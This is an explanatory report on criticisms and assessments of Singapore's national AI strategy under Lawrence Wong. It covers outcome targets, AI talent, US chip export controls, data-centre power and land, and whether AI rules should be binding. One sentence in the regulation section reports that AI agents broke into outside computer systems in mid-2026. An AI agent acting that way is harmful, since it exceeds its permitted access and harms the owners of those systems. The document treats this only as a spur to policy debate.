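# Criticisms and assessments of Singapore's AI strategy under Lawrence Wong

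## What is Wong's AI strategy, and can its success be measured?

Singapore's National AI Strategy is the government's plan for developing artificial intelligence (AI) and spreading its use among companies, public agencies and workers. Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister and finance minister, introduced the current version, NAIS 2.0, on 4 December 2023 in the speech *Launch of Singapore's Second National AI Strategy* (2023). He is now prime minister, and since February 2026 he has chaired the National AI Council, which directs AI policy across government. The most general criticism of his agenda is that the government counts AI activity but seldom reports the results.

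### From NAIS 2.0 to the National AI Council

NAIS 2.0 has ten "enablers", areas of work such as industry, research, talent, data and computing power. The ministry responsible, now the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), set a three-to-five-year horizon for the plan in *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2 to uplift Singapore's social and economic potential* (2023), so December 2026 is the earliest it can be judged by that standard.

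At first the government left much of the initiative to each industry. In September 2025 Poh Li San, an MP of the governing People's Action Party (PAP), asked whether the government planned a national AI task force. MDDI (2025) replied that NAIS 2.0 did not presume a centralised body was best suited to the job. Wong announced such a body, the National AI Council, in his Budget speech of 12 February 2026 (Singapore government, *FY2026 Budget Statement*, 2026). He also announced four "AI missions", national programmes to apply AI in advanced manufacturing, connectivity, finance and healthcare. For businesses, he added a Champions of AI programme for firms that want to rebuild their whole business around AI, wider grants for AI software, and a 400% tax deduction on up to S$50,000 of AI spending a year for two years. He said Singapore had to go beyond individual pilots and that each mission would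 have "clear objectives and tangible outcomes".

Josephine Teo, the minister who heads MDDI, announced an update to the strategy on 20 May 2026. MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026) lists ten refreshed priorities, one for each enabler. They include the AI missions, wider use of AI in government, research, workforce skills, data, computing power and Singapore's role as an international meeting place. The four mission sectors produced around 40% of Singapore's GDP in 2025, and the full update describes how AI might help each one, by detecting financial crime, managing denser air traffic, supporting doctors' diagnoses and speeding up product design in factories. *S'pore seeks to be a better society enabled by AI* (Devaraj, 2026) reported that in October Wong described a broader overall goal, for AI to improve lives at a pace that lets the benefits spread widely, which is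 harder to measure than factory output.

### Who the critics are

The critics include the Workers' Party (WP), the main opposition party, and PAP backbenchers, who belong to the governing party but hold no office. Nominated MPs, who are unelected and belong to no party, have also pushed for results, as have academics and business figures writing in the press. Few of them reject the strategy, and the WP supported the 2026 Budget. Much of the argument is about what the government should publish about the strategy.

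MPs have two main ways of getting an answer. They can speak in the annual Budget debate and in the Committee of Supply, the sittings that follow it, where Parliament examines each ministry's plans. They can also file a parliamentary question, which a minister answers orally or in writing, and the ministry publishes the reply. A question filed for oral answer sometimes gets a written reply instead, as Poh's question about a task force did, so the MP can't immediately ask the minister a follow-up question.

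Much of the outside evidence comes from organisations with a stake in the outcome. Microsoft, which publishes two of the favourable surveys discussed below, is investing S$7 billion in cloud and AI infrastructure in Singapore. The consultancy PwC contributed to The Straits Times' *Singapore firms cheer Budget 2026's AI and globalisation push* (2026), which said that small firms would need help to sustain AI as well as adopt it, and consultancies sell that help. These interests do not make the findings wrong, but they are a reason to look closely at what each source measures.

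### The call for published results

The Budget debate opened on 24 February 2026. According to Lee Li Ying (2026), in *MPs urge clear targets to measure impact of S'pore's AI push*, most of the first day's speakers wanted the government to track results such as productivity and pay. Two PAP backbenchers, Yip Hon Weng and Mariam Jaafar, were among those who asked which measures it would publish each year. The suggestions were specific:

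- the net number of new roles created
- how quickly workers move into new roles
- the proportion of smaller firms (SMEs, or small and medium-sized enterprises) whose use of AI has grown past the pilot stage
- the number of jobs displaced by AI

Jaafar also asked whether the government would change course if the strategy failed to raise wages. The last item on the list would be the hardest to collect, since a firm that cuts staff rarely does so for only one reason. The SME measure would be much easier to collect, because the government already surveys firms on their use of AI.

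Pritam Singh, the WP's leader, asked for a detailed public "report card" on every jobs policy. In his speech that day, *Taking care of our own (Budget 2026)*, he called for clear requirements before the state paid out any AI grant. He cited as a warning the Productivity and Innovation Credit, an earlier subsidy that some claimants abused by setting up shell companies and listing phantom employees. The government was also about to commit S$37 billion to its next five-year research plan without, he said, a comprehensive report on what the previous S$25 billion had achieved. Singh also proposed tying the National Bonus, a variable part of ministers' pay, to good jobs for Singaporeans in the age of AI. He did not define a good job, and the proposal would depend heavily on that definition.

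In *Speech By Mr Mark Lee Kean Phi* (2026), Lee, a nominated MP, proposed tying the incentives themselves to results. He argued that most SMEs know about AI but lack the capacity to integrate it, and that vague rules on which spending qualifies could produce a "two-speed economy" of transformed large firms and small ones with isolated tools. He suggested one layer of support to reduce the risk of adopting AI, and a second to pay enhanced rebates, possibly up to 90% of qualifying costs, to firms that showed sustained gains in output per worker, value added per employee or energy efficiency. This is the most practical of the proposals, because firms could document such gains from their own accounts, but it would also pay businesses the most. Two days later, in *Making AI work for the Singaporean worker (Budget 2026)*, the WP's Andre Low called for an "AI Gains Audit".

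Jasmin Lau, minister of state at MDDI, gave the first reply on 24 February itself. She said the government would shift funding from adoption to implementation and the redesign of business processes. She added that it would be accountable but did not want paperwork to deter SMEs already short of resources.

Wong closed the debate on 26 February. In the Singapore government's *Budget Debate Round-Up Speech*, he left programme-specific questions to the Committee of Supply and addressed AI mainly by discussing the labour market. Nearly 91% of employees were in permanent jobs, a record, and vacancies outnumbered jobseekers. He promised that Singapore would not have jobless growth. He set no numerical target for AI in the speech and did not commit to the annual measures that Yip and Jaafar had requested.

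On 2 March, in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026*, Teo announced support for 10,000 enterprises and 100,000 workers. She also answered Singh and Lee on grants, promising safeguards while trying to keep the rules from becoming too onerous. Lau went a little further in another debate, saying in *Speech by MOS Jasmin Lau for Parliamentary Motion* that the government expects companies to deliver clear outcomes for workers where public resources support their transformation. Singh had asked for a stricter test, with requirements set before payment. Neither Wong's remarks on AI nor Teo's March speech addressed the proposal on ministers' pay.

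### What the targets count

In the May update, the Singapore government restated Teo's two targets and set out others. Most of them count people or firms that take part in a programme.

| Target | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Support 10,000 enterprises to move from experiments to operational use of AI | Three years | Participation: firms that receive support |
| Support 100,000 workers to become "AI bilingual", able to combine AI with their own profession | Three years | Participation: workers who receive support |
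| Upskill 40,000 tech professionals | Three years | Participation: people trained |
| Triple the pool of AI practitioners to 15,000 | Five years | Size of the specialist workforce |
| Four AI missions | None given | No numerical goal |

The practitioner target comes closest to an outcome because it describes the workforce Singapore would end up with, though it does not specify what those specialists would produce. The enterprise target could become an outcome measure if the government counted only firms that had made AI part of their operations, but the update contains no test for this. None of its targets covers productivity, wages or net jobs, and the missions, for which Wong had promised tangible outcomes in February, have no figures. Because the missions were only three months old at that point, it is fairer to criticise their lack of goals than their lack of results.

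The update reports results only for individual projects. An AI tool at the Urban Redevelopment Authority halved the time needed to draft tender conditions for land sales. Another, at the Land Transport Authority, cut the reporting time for a security assessment from two weeks to one day. These are outcome measures, but the government chose the examples and did not combine them into a figure for the public service as a whole. The update also gives many counts of activity, including more than 70 company AI centres, 31,000 bots built by public officers, and 150 events at a co-working space for the AI community.

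In parliament, He Ting Ru of the Workers' Party asked whether AI training and research commitments from 2022, including an extra US$50 million, had met their objectives, and how the government knew. MDDI (2026) replied that an apprenticeship programme had trained over 400 people and that more than 85% of graduates had taken AI engineering-related roles, with the rest joining the national programme AI Singapore. Job placement is an outcome, and the figure is good. But the count of trainees starts in 2018, four years before the funding He Ting Ru asked about, and the reply gave no target to compare it with.

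In August 2026 the PAP's Saktiandi Supaat asked how the government measures productivity gains from generative AI in the public service. MDDI (2026) said that almost 70% of public officers used AI tools regularly, but that counting AI systems would not meaningfully measure progress. It said success depended on whether AI helped officers work better and serve the public more efficiently. The ministry thus agreed with the critics on this principle, but its answer included no figures for time saved, cost or quality of service. It left the assessment to individual agencies.

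*Singapore should not focus only on productivity gains from AI* (Kapur, 2026) argues that long-term gains depend more on how people learn and adopt the technology. This weakens the case for using output per worker as the only measure of success. It also doesn't support a target that counts course places, since enrolment is a poor measure of how well people learned.

### Pilots and deployment

Lawyers and managers see the measurement problem in pilots that never become normal business. In *Singapore has an AI strategy, but does it have a deployment plan?* (2026), which appeared in The Straits Times on 3 August, Tan Chong Huat and Tan Poh Hwee wrote that Singapore has plenty of strategies, funding schemes and research programmes, and that the harder question is whether these change how companies and agencies work. In their view, pilot projects show effort but not whether AI creates economic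 value. They wanted grants to lead to measurable adoption and the missions to lead to systems in production. The point was reinforced for them by a July conference in Beijing, where they were struck by AI at work in factories, transport networks and hospitals. However, a conference is a showcase, so it is a poor basis for comparing how much value two countries get from AI.

Others had given similar warnings about execution. In a May Business Times article republished by Singapore Management University, Khoo Guan Seng and Annie Koh compared individual experiments with AI to assembling a shelf, and company-wide use to fitting out a building. They added that many SMEs see AI mainly as a way to cut costs, which leads to smaller headcounts. Yu (2026) argues in *Workers shouldn't have to figure out AI on their own* that national direction brings real change for employees only when employers redesign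 work job by job.

The government has conceded much of this. In the May update, it wrote that most businesses and workers adopting AI were still experimenting and that few had seen returns across a whole enterprise, citing research by the consultancy McKinsey. Teo told company directors in July, in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at SID Digital & Tech Forum* (2026), that small projects were a good start but that companies needed to move beyond them. The remaining disagreement is about how to prove that the new programmes work better than the pilots before them. A count of firms using AI in production, with the gains they made, would show this, but the government has yet to set such a measure for the missions.

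### Adoption figures and rankings

Singapore does well in most international comparisons. The government's update cites third place in the 2025 Global AI Index, compiled by Tortoise Media, which scores countries on investment, innovation and implementation, and second place in Microsoft's 2025 report on how widely people use AI. CNA's *Singapore leading Southeast Asia in AI use and adoption* (2026) reported a finding by Google, the state investor Temasek and the consultancy Bain that about seven in ten of the working population use AI, at nearly six times the regional average intensity. These results cover capacity and use, but they don't measure what Singapore's policies added, or whether wages and productivity rose as a result.

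Teo herself has cautioned against taking comfort in the rankings. She told the directors in July that Singapore usually comes third, fourth or fifth, but that the gap to the country ahead is "vast" and the countries behind are close.

The figures for companies are much lower than those for individuals. According to the May update, three quarters of the workforce use AI. Adoption among SMEs rose from 4.2% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024, and among larger firms from 44.0% to 62.5%. This fast growth counts in the strategy's favour, but little is required to count as an adopter. In March, Teo described a similar SME figure as firms that use AI "in some way". The 2024 data also predate the National AI Council by more than a year, so they cannot show whether the Council or the missions have had any effect.

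Teo acknowledged the mismatch again on 17 November 2026. In San Francisco, she described a gap between how productive Singaporeans feel when using AI personally and how they use it at work, according to Ng Wei Kai (2026) in *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*. She cited figures from the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI that rank Singapore very high in use per person, and said that such companies could help close the gap by setting up in the country. Official counts may also miss gains from personal use. For example, the time an analyst saves by writing a summary with a private chatbot may not appear in the firm's records. A March commentary, Singapore Law Watch's *The rise of shadow productivity in the age of AI*, distinguished private use, which speeds up single tasks, from integrated systems, which change how a whole organisation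 works.

Surveys of workers have given mixed results. The Star's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026) reported Microsoft's finding that 66% of AI users in Singapore produce work they could not have created a year earlier, compared with 58% globally. This is closer to a measure of outcomes than a usage rate is, but it relies on users' own judgement and excludes people who do not use AI. A month later, Singapore Business Review's *Singapore workers open to AI but slow to use it daily* (2026) described desk workers in Singapore as among the least sceptical in the world about AI and among the slowest to use it daily at work.

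National averages can also hide who is being left out. *The Singaporean workers who feel AI has nothing to do with them* (2026), a Straits Times article by Irene Ng and three co-authors, describes a study of AI inequality among young Singaporeans. One of the writers struggled to recruit lower-income participants despite trying for four months through social workers, while higher-income young adults were eager to talk about their discoveries. Trouble finding volunteers is weak evidence about how many people use AI, but the adoption figures in the May update aren't broken down by income, so they can't confirm or dispel the concern.

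## Does Singapore have the people, chips, power and land?

The strategy depends on AI specialists, advanced chips, electricity and land for data centres, and Singapore is short of all four. In the May update, the government conceded that it would be hard to host enough computing power within its energy, land and climate limits. Chips became the most urgent problem in November 2026, when the United States began requiring licences to export them to Singapore.

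### AI specialists

The NAIS 2.0 target is 15,000 AI practitioners, people with technical skills such as data science and machine learning. To reach it, Singapore has to add about 10,000 in five years. The government reported "good momentum" in the update but gave no current count, so outsiders can't tell whether Singapore is on course.

The apprenticeship programme that MDDI cited in Parliament takes only around 50 trainees a year, so most of the growth has to come from universities, company training and recruitment abroad. The government has expanded placements at firms such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and the telecoms company Singtel, and sends some practitioners to work with the engineers who build Singapore's national language model. A loss of entry-level jobs would make it harder for graduates to become experienced specialists.

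Foreign specialists already fill part of the gap. In 2023 the Ministry of Manpower put AI scientists and engineers on its list of occupations short of local workers, which gives foreign applicants extra points towards a work pass. The 15,000 target does not separate citizens from foreigners, so Singapore could reach it largely by recruiting abroad. That would give companies the skills they need, but it would do less to provide the good jobs for Singaporeans that Pritam Singh wanted to tie to ministers' bonuses.

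Singapore faces its toughest competition for talent when recruiting researchers. The government has committed over S$1 billion to public AI research and talent from 2025 to 2030, and a visiting professorship had brought in nine international researchers by May 2026. The government also points to Singaporeans who have returned, including two assistant professors who joined the National University of Singapore after doctorates at American universities. But RAISE.SG, its network for Singapore-linked AI professionals, has over 200 members, many of them at leading companies and research institutions around the world. They are useful contacts, but also a sign of how attractive jobs elsewhere are.

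Foreign laboratories in Singapore can keep some of these people in the country. Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research Asia have teams there, and Ng reported that OpenAI started an applied AI lab in May and Anthropic opened an office in October. But these laboratories can also outbid universities and local firms for staff.

The government's main answer to the shortage of AI talent is to rely less on specialists. It says the "biggest shift since 2023" is the growing value of "AI bilingual" workers, such as accountants and lawyers who can also use AI. This is a reasonable way to spread the use of AI, because better tools require less technical skill. It does not help much with research or building models, which still need scarce experts. The government has written that attracting a critical mass of talent is harder for a small country.

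### The US chip rule

The US Commerce Department announced a new rule on 16 November 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. Anyone sending advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now needs a US licence, unless the sender meets reporting requirements and the chips are going to a company that is headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is.

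The rule also restricts renting out computing power. A company needs a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to firms headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and is open for comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February to obtain a licence.

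The threshold for a "significant" amount of computing power is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. That is a small cluster by the standards of large AI companies. Operators cannot stay below the threshold by spreading the chips over several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that work as one system.

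US officials worry that Chinese companies can rent chips they are not allowed to buy, or obtain them through intermediaries. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, is the best-known case. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reported allegations that it funnelled over US$7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Commerce Department wrote that the five countries on its list "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and it threatened further restrictions on any country that tolerates evasion.

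#### Who is exposed

The exemption favours American companies operating in Singapore over local ones. Ramkishen Rajan, a professor at the National University of Singapore, pointed out that two firms in the same building could face different rules because of where their headquarters are (Young, 2026, *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*).

Singtel is the clearest example. It rents out AI chips through a service called RE:AI, mainly to public-sector and research agencies. Singtel has installed 4 megawatts (MW) of the service's 6 MW capacity and plans to deploy the rest from the last quarter of its 2027 financial year. It expects minimal impact and says it re-exports no chips. Minimal impact is plausible for the installed equipment, but the remaining 2 MW and later upgrades could need licences.

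Companies that use American cloud services are better protected. The government's S$150 million Enterprise Compute Initiative, which gives businesses cloud credits and advice, works with Google, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle, all headquartered in the United States. More than 350 companies had joined by May. The Singapore government says AWS plans to spend S$23.5 billion in the country by 2028, including on cloud infrastructure. The rule may therefore barely reduce the computing power available in Singapore, while increasing the share that American firms control.

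Chip supplies could still suffer in the short term. On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (The Straits Times, 2026) relayed the report and said it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. The next day Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said that Singapore had not confirmed the report (Lim, 2026, *Singapore has not confirmed reports of Nvidia shipment halts*).

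#### Singapore's reply

The government says it wants "trusted access", meaning that legitimate companies in Singapore can continue to get advanced chips. MDDI and the trade ministry used the phrase in a joint statement within hours of the announcement (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). On 17 November Josephine Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the US official responsible for export controls, and the two governments agreed to follow up on practical arrangements.

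Lawrence Wong argued that Singapore could manage the effect on trade. Most advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reported that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's global chip revenue in 2025 figures, but only 1% of the chips were used there. Wong was more concerned about that 1%, because local companies and data centres depend on it. The gap between sales and use also helps explain American suspicion, since a sale booked in Singapore is weak evidence of where the chips end up.

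Wong also offered to help the United States check how companies use their chips, as Singapore had done in June 2025 when US officials inspected Megaspeed. He said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but does not want companies to use Singapore to get around them. A week later he said that the two governments were working on a mechanism that would let the United States do its own enforcement. *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong Pei Ting, 2026) reports that he also said Singapore had asked Washington for information on the Megaspeed case and "not all of it was forthcoming". Gan said the government was reviewing how to strengthen its own regulation and monitoring, but needed evidence from other countries about what happens outside Singapore.

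On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation and said that trustworthy entities would continue to get American technology, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). He also wanted Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres. His remarks are encouraging, but they do not exempt local buyers from needing a licence. A better test of trusted access will be how quickly the Commerce Department approves applications from firms such as Singtel.

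### Public compute and the national language models

Singapore's public computing power for AI research is modest. The National Supercomputing Centre's ASPIRE 2A+ has 320 H100 chips, while Elon Musk's company xAI started up a cluster of 100,000 in 2024. ASPIRE 2A+ is enough to adapt existing models and run scientific simulations, but far too small to train a model that could compete with the best ones, though Singapore has not set itself that goal. The government planned to deploy a larger machine, ASPIRE 2B, from 2026, and to combine it with cloud services and partner centres abroad.

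Singapore's national language models have relied partly on foreign models. AI Singapore, the national AI programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. It trained the first versions from scratch but built later ones on open models from abroad, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. The public research agency A*STAR leads work on MERaLiON, a model for the region's spoken languages and accents. Early versions combined a speech component from OpenAI's Whisper with SEA-LION.

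This dependence has limits. Nobody can take back a model that AI Singapore has already downloaded, and Singapore has published the regional language data it collected, which others can use to adapt a different model. The approach has also produced a model that people use. By May 2026, SEA-LION had over 60 deployments in the region, and the Indonesian technology company GoTo had used it as the base for its own model. But if foreign developers stopped releasing strong open models, Singapore would have to keep adapting older ones or pay for access to closed ones, because it does not have the chips to train replacements itself.

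### Power and land

Electricity has restricted data centres in Singapore for longer than chip supplies have. The government paused approvals for new ones in 2019, and by 2020 data centres used about 7% of the country's electricity. The government reopened applications in 2022 with a pilot competition, and in 2023 it awarded about 80 MW to four winners. Companies now obtain capacity mainly through such competitions, although a separate scheme serves those that offer Singapore something distinctive.

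The second competition, DC-CFA2, offered about 200 MW, and the government chose four winners in August 2026. Bidders had to get at least half of their power from green sources and achieve a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.25 or less. PUE is a data centre's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers, with most of the difference going to cooling. If the 200 MW refers to computing equipment, as capacity figures usually do, the new sites could draw up to 250 MW. If it refers to total power, their computers would get at least 160 MW.

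Estimates of Singapore's existing data centre capacity range from about 1 to 1.4 gigawatts (GW). The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates the sector, gave the higher figure in its *Green Data Centre Roadmap* (2024), so the comparisons below use 1.4 GW.

| Project | Capacity | Share of Singapore's installed 1.4 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot competition, awarded 2023 | About 80 MW | 6% |
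| DC-CFA2, awarded 2026 | About 200 MW | 14% |
| Planned Jurong Island park | Up to 700 MW | 50% |
| One AI campus in Abilene, Texas | About 1.2 GW | 86% |

DC-CFA2 is a substantial addition for Singapore, but it is only a sixth of the size of the Abilene campus, which serves OpenAI. Four operators will share the capacity, and they don't have to use all of it for AI. Singapore can run many AI services on that much power, but it can't host the largest training projects.

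The Jurong Island park would be a much bigger step. In October 2025 the government set aside about 20 hectares there for a low-carbon data-centre park of up to 700 MW. The small size of the site suggests that land for the buildings is less of an obstacle than power. The Energy Market Authority projected in 2024 that Singapore's peak electricity demand would reach 10.1 to 11.8 GW by 2030. A 700 MW load would be about 6% to 7% of that.

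Finding green power is harder still, because natural gas generates about 95% of Singapore's electricity. As a rough estimate, supplying half of a constant 700 MW load from local solar panels would take 2,500 hectares, over a hundred times the area of the park and more than 3% of the country. Rooftops and reservoirs can provide some of this space, but the park would probably still need imported electricity or low-carbon fuels. The government plans to import about 6 GW of low-carbon electricity by 2035, mostly through cables that companies have yet to build.

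### Can Johor and Batam provide the scale?

Singapore could respond to these limits by hosting only the work that gains most from being there, such as services for banks, hospitals and government agencies. It could leave large-scale computing to Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia, which have more land and are close enough for fast connections. This makes technical sense because training a model can take weeks, so a few milliseconds of extra delay hardly matter. The government's process for awarding capacity also fits this approach, since it judges bids on their strategic and economic value as well as their energy use.

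But Malaysia's power supply is also limited. By early 2025 its national electricity company, Tenaga Nasional, had signed agreements to supply data centres with up to nearly 6 GW, compared with peak demand of around 20 GW across Peninsular Malaysia. Data centres take years to reach their contracted maximum, if they reach it at all, which gives Malaysia time to build power stations and grid connections. Companies from Singapore will still have to compete for that supply with Malaysian users and with American and Chinese technology firms.

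The US rule is a more immediate problem because it covers Malaysia and Indonesia as well as Singapore. A Singaporean company that moves a project to Johor or Batam still needs a licence for its chips. Singtel, for instance, has data-centre projects with local partners in both places, so it could need licences in all three countries. American cloud companies can use their exemption in all three. The division of labour therefore still works for a Singaporean business that rents computing power from Microsoft or AWS, but it does little to protect one that wants to own its computing power.

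Governments in the region have also become more cautious. According to Ang, Malaysia is checking whether companies re-exported chips brought into the country, and Indonesia is reviewing how the rule will affect data-centre investment. Garekar wrote that the American crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom. That would free some electricity in Johor but leave Singapore with fewer places to send the work it cannot host.

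Singapore also hopes to buy electricity from the same neighbours. Unless Malaysia and Indonesia build enough new generation for both uses, the power consumed by data centres in Johor and Batam won't be available for export to Jurong Island. The two parts of Singapore's plan could therefore compete for electricity, and the Malaysian and Indonesian governments will decide what power stations to build and how much power to export.

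## Should Singapore's AI rules be binding?

Unlike the European Union, Singapore has no single law that covers AI in every sector. The government relies on voluntary guidelines, sector regulators and laws against particular harms. Since October 2025, MPs from both the PAP and the WP have asked when the guidelines might become requirements. Ministers have not said when that would happen, but they have been more willing to discuss regulation since AI agents broke into outside computer systems in mid-2026.

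### Which rules bind now?

The best-known guidelines are the Model AI Governance Framework, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched in 2019. Under it, organisations should make their AI systems explainable, transparent and fair, and assign particular people to oversee them. In January 2026 Teo launched a version for AI agents, which plan and take actions with limited human direction. IMDA described it as the first of its kind in the world, according to Marketing-Interactive's *IMDA sets guardrails for agentic AI with new framework*.

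*Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, covers the framework's main precautions. Organisations should limit the tools and outside systems an agent can reach, keep its actions traceable, and require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps. They should also audit that oversight regularly, because people who approve many routine requests can stop checking them.

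The government launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit, in 2022. Companies use it to test AI systems against governance principles and record the results, which they can show to customers or regulators. Some contracts and regulators require evidence of testing, but no general rule requires companies to use AI Verify.

| Instrument | Who or what it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
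| Model AI Governance Framework, including the version for agents | Organisations that use AI | Voluntary |
| AI Verify | Companies that choose to test their systems | Voluntary |
| Transparency guidelines for chatbots (July 2026) | Organisations that offer generative AI chatbots | Voluntary |
| AI guidelines of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | Financial firms | Supervisory expectations |
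| Codes of Practice for Online Safety | Designated social media services and app stores | Binding |
| 2024 amendment to election law | Manipulated content of candidates in online election advertising | Binding |

The financial guidelines fall between binding law and voluntary guidance. MAS consulted on them in November 2025, and Compliance Week's *Singapore regulator tells financial firms to tighten AI oversight* (2026) reported that firms must meet MAS's expectations by 7 October 2027. Ignoring an MAS guideline is not in itself an offence, but MAS considers whether a firm follows its guidelines when judging how well the firm manages risk. A bank therefore has a stronger reason to comply than a retailer has to follow IMDA's framework.

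The EU and China have gone further than Singapore. The EU sorts AI systems by risk and bans the most harmful uses, and China has several regulations on matters such as data and content labels, as Chee (2026) explained in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* The United States, like Singapore, has no national AI law.

### What MPs asked, and what they were told

In October 2025, Andre Low of the WP asked what specific plan the government had to regulate agents and whether it would include new legal powers. MDDI (2025) acknowledged that agents bring new risks and said it was reviewing how to strengthen its frameworks to account for agents' autonomy. But it described many of those risks as extensions of existing ones, which laws such as the Personal Data Protection Act already covered. It gave no timetable for the review and did not say whether it would seek new powers. The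 voluntary agent framework that followed three months later provided part of the plan Low had asked for.

In February 2026 the PAP's Cai Yinzhou asked about Grok, the xAI chatbot that Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked, and whether IMDA would require content filters and digital watermarks, which identify AI-generated material, for high-risk tools. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing, and that it would update its policies as they matured. This is a better argument against requiring watermarks, which users can often remove, than against requiring filters, which the large chatbot companies already use. MDDI did not answer Cai's question about how it would audit AI models for compliance with the Model AI Governance Framework.

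In May, Sylvia Lim of the WP asked what would trigger a move from the voluntary agent framework to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors, and how humans could be accountable for agents that don't have to disclose what they are. MDDI (2026) said that organisations should tell users when they are dealing with an agent and should not allow irreversible actions without human review. Both are recommendations from the voluntary framework she was questioning. The ministry conceded that safeguards were still evolving and promised to adjust the framework as necessary, but it did not say what would trigger enforceable standards.

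#### AI in hiring

The day before, Patrick Tay, a PAP MP and trade union leader, had asked the Ministry of Manpower to consider four measures that some advanced economies use to regulate AI in employment: risk assessments, human oversight, a right to know when an employer uses AI, and penalties for breaking the rules. The ministry replied in its *Written Answer to PQ on Strengthening Safeguards for Employment-Related AI* (2026) that the EU and the US had legislated, that the UK and Australia had published non-binding guidelines, and that the effects of these measures were not clear. The government was studying the matter with unions and employers, under the National AI Council, before choosing an approach. Legislation remains possible, but the ministry gave no date for a decision and took no position on any of Tay's four measures.

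In the meantime, it said, employers who use AI must follow existing guidelines on fair employment and the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act. These cover discrimination whether it comes from a manager or a program. A right to know matters because rejected applicants will find these rules harder to use if they don't know that a program was used to assess their application.

#### The July reply on risk thresholds

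The government promised in its May strategy update to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". In July, the PAP's Alex Yeo asked which risk factors or thresholds would determine when it did so. MDDI (2026) named three factors: how an organisation deploys the technology, what harm it may cause, and whether existing measures deal with that harm. It did not set a threshold for any of them.

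These are sensible factors, but almost any decision could be consistent with them. The government could set a threshold without using a number, for example by listing decisions that no company may leave entirely to AI, such as refusing someone a job or a loan. Yeo had also asked whether the ministry would require meaningful human oversight of fully automated decisions, but the ministry did not answer that part of his question.

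The government's most useful concession was that sector guidelines may not be for compliance "at the outset" but give regulators feedback for future policies. It thus accepts that some voluntary guidance may be a step towards rules.

MPs learned little more from later questions. When Cai asked in August whether MDDI would impose mandatory requirements on high-consequence uses, MDDI (2026) referred him to the July reply. Five of the questions that MPs filed for oral answer between October 2025 and August 2026, including those from Low, Cai and Tay, received written replies instead, so the MPs could not ask follow-up questions.

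Most of these MPs belong to the governing PAP, so the demand is hard to dismiss as opposition politics. The party's own publication, Petir, has promoted similar calls. Its *Trust and safety for Singaporeans in the age of generative AI* (2026) described calls by Christopher de Souza and Sharael Taha for stronger safeguards and accountability.

### Labels and disclosure

The government has been more willing to discuss informing consumers about AI than restricting it. In May, Teo said it was in talks with technology companies about "nutrition labels" for consumer applications, which would state each application's intended uses and limitations. She said the labels might be voluntary at first, with the government deciding on the next step once it knew how well they worked, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore in talks with tech firms about adding ‘nutrition labels’* (2026).

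The PAP's Cassandra Lee doubted that descriptions alone would change how young people use AI, and asked whether the government would also require age checks and safe default settings. MDDI (2026) said it was consulting service providers, including on how labels could shape behaviour, and pointed to age-check rules for app stores that had taken effect on 1 April. Those rules are binding, but they apply when someone downloads an app, and many people use chatbots through a web browser.

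In July IMDA published its chatbot guidelines, which include a standard "infocard" for consumers (Singapore Business Review, *IMDA launches infocard standard for AI chatbot transparency*, 2026). Lee then asked whether disclosure would become mandatory for sensitive uses, such as those involving healthcare, children or personal data. MDDI (2026) called the guidelines a "voluntary baseline" and repeated the three factors from July. It was more open to requiring labels on AI-generated content. In reply to another question from Yeo, MDDI (2026) said it would follow the technical standards for watermarks and records of a file's origin, and assess whether to mandate them.

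The firmest proposal came from the privacy regulator, which said in July that organisations should have to give people a specific notice when they use personal data to train AI, instead of relying on a broad privacy policy (Lee Li Ying, 2026, *Singapore proposes mandatory notification when firms use personal data for AI training*). The new rules would be guidelines, but the regulator would use them to apply a data protection law that already binds companies.

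### The case for existing law and testing

Lim How Khang, who teaches law and computer science at Singapore Management University, has written the fullest defence of the current arrangement. In *Assurance as Infrastructure* (Lim, 2026), he argues that evidence of safety can serve some of the functions of a general AI statute. His argument has three parts.

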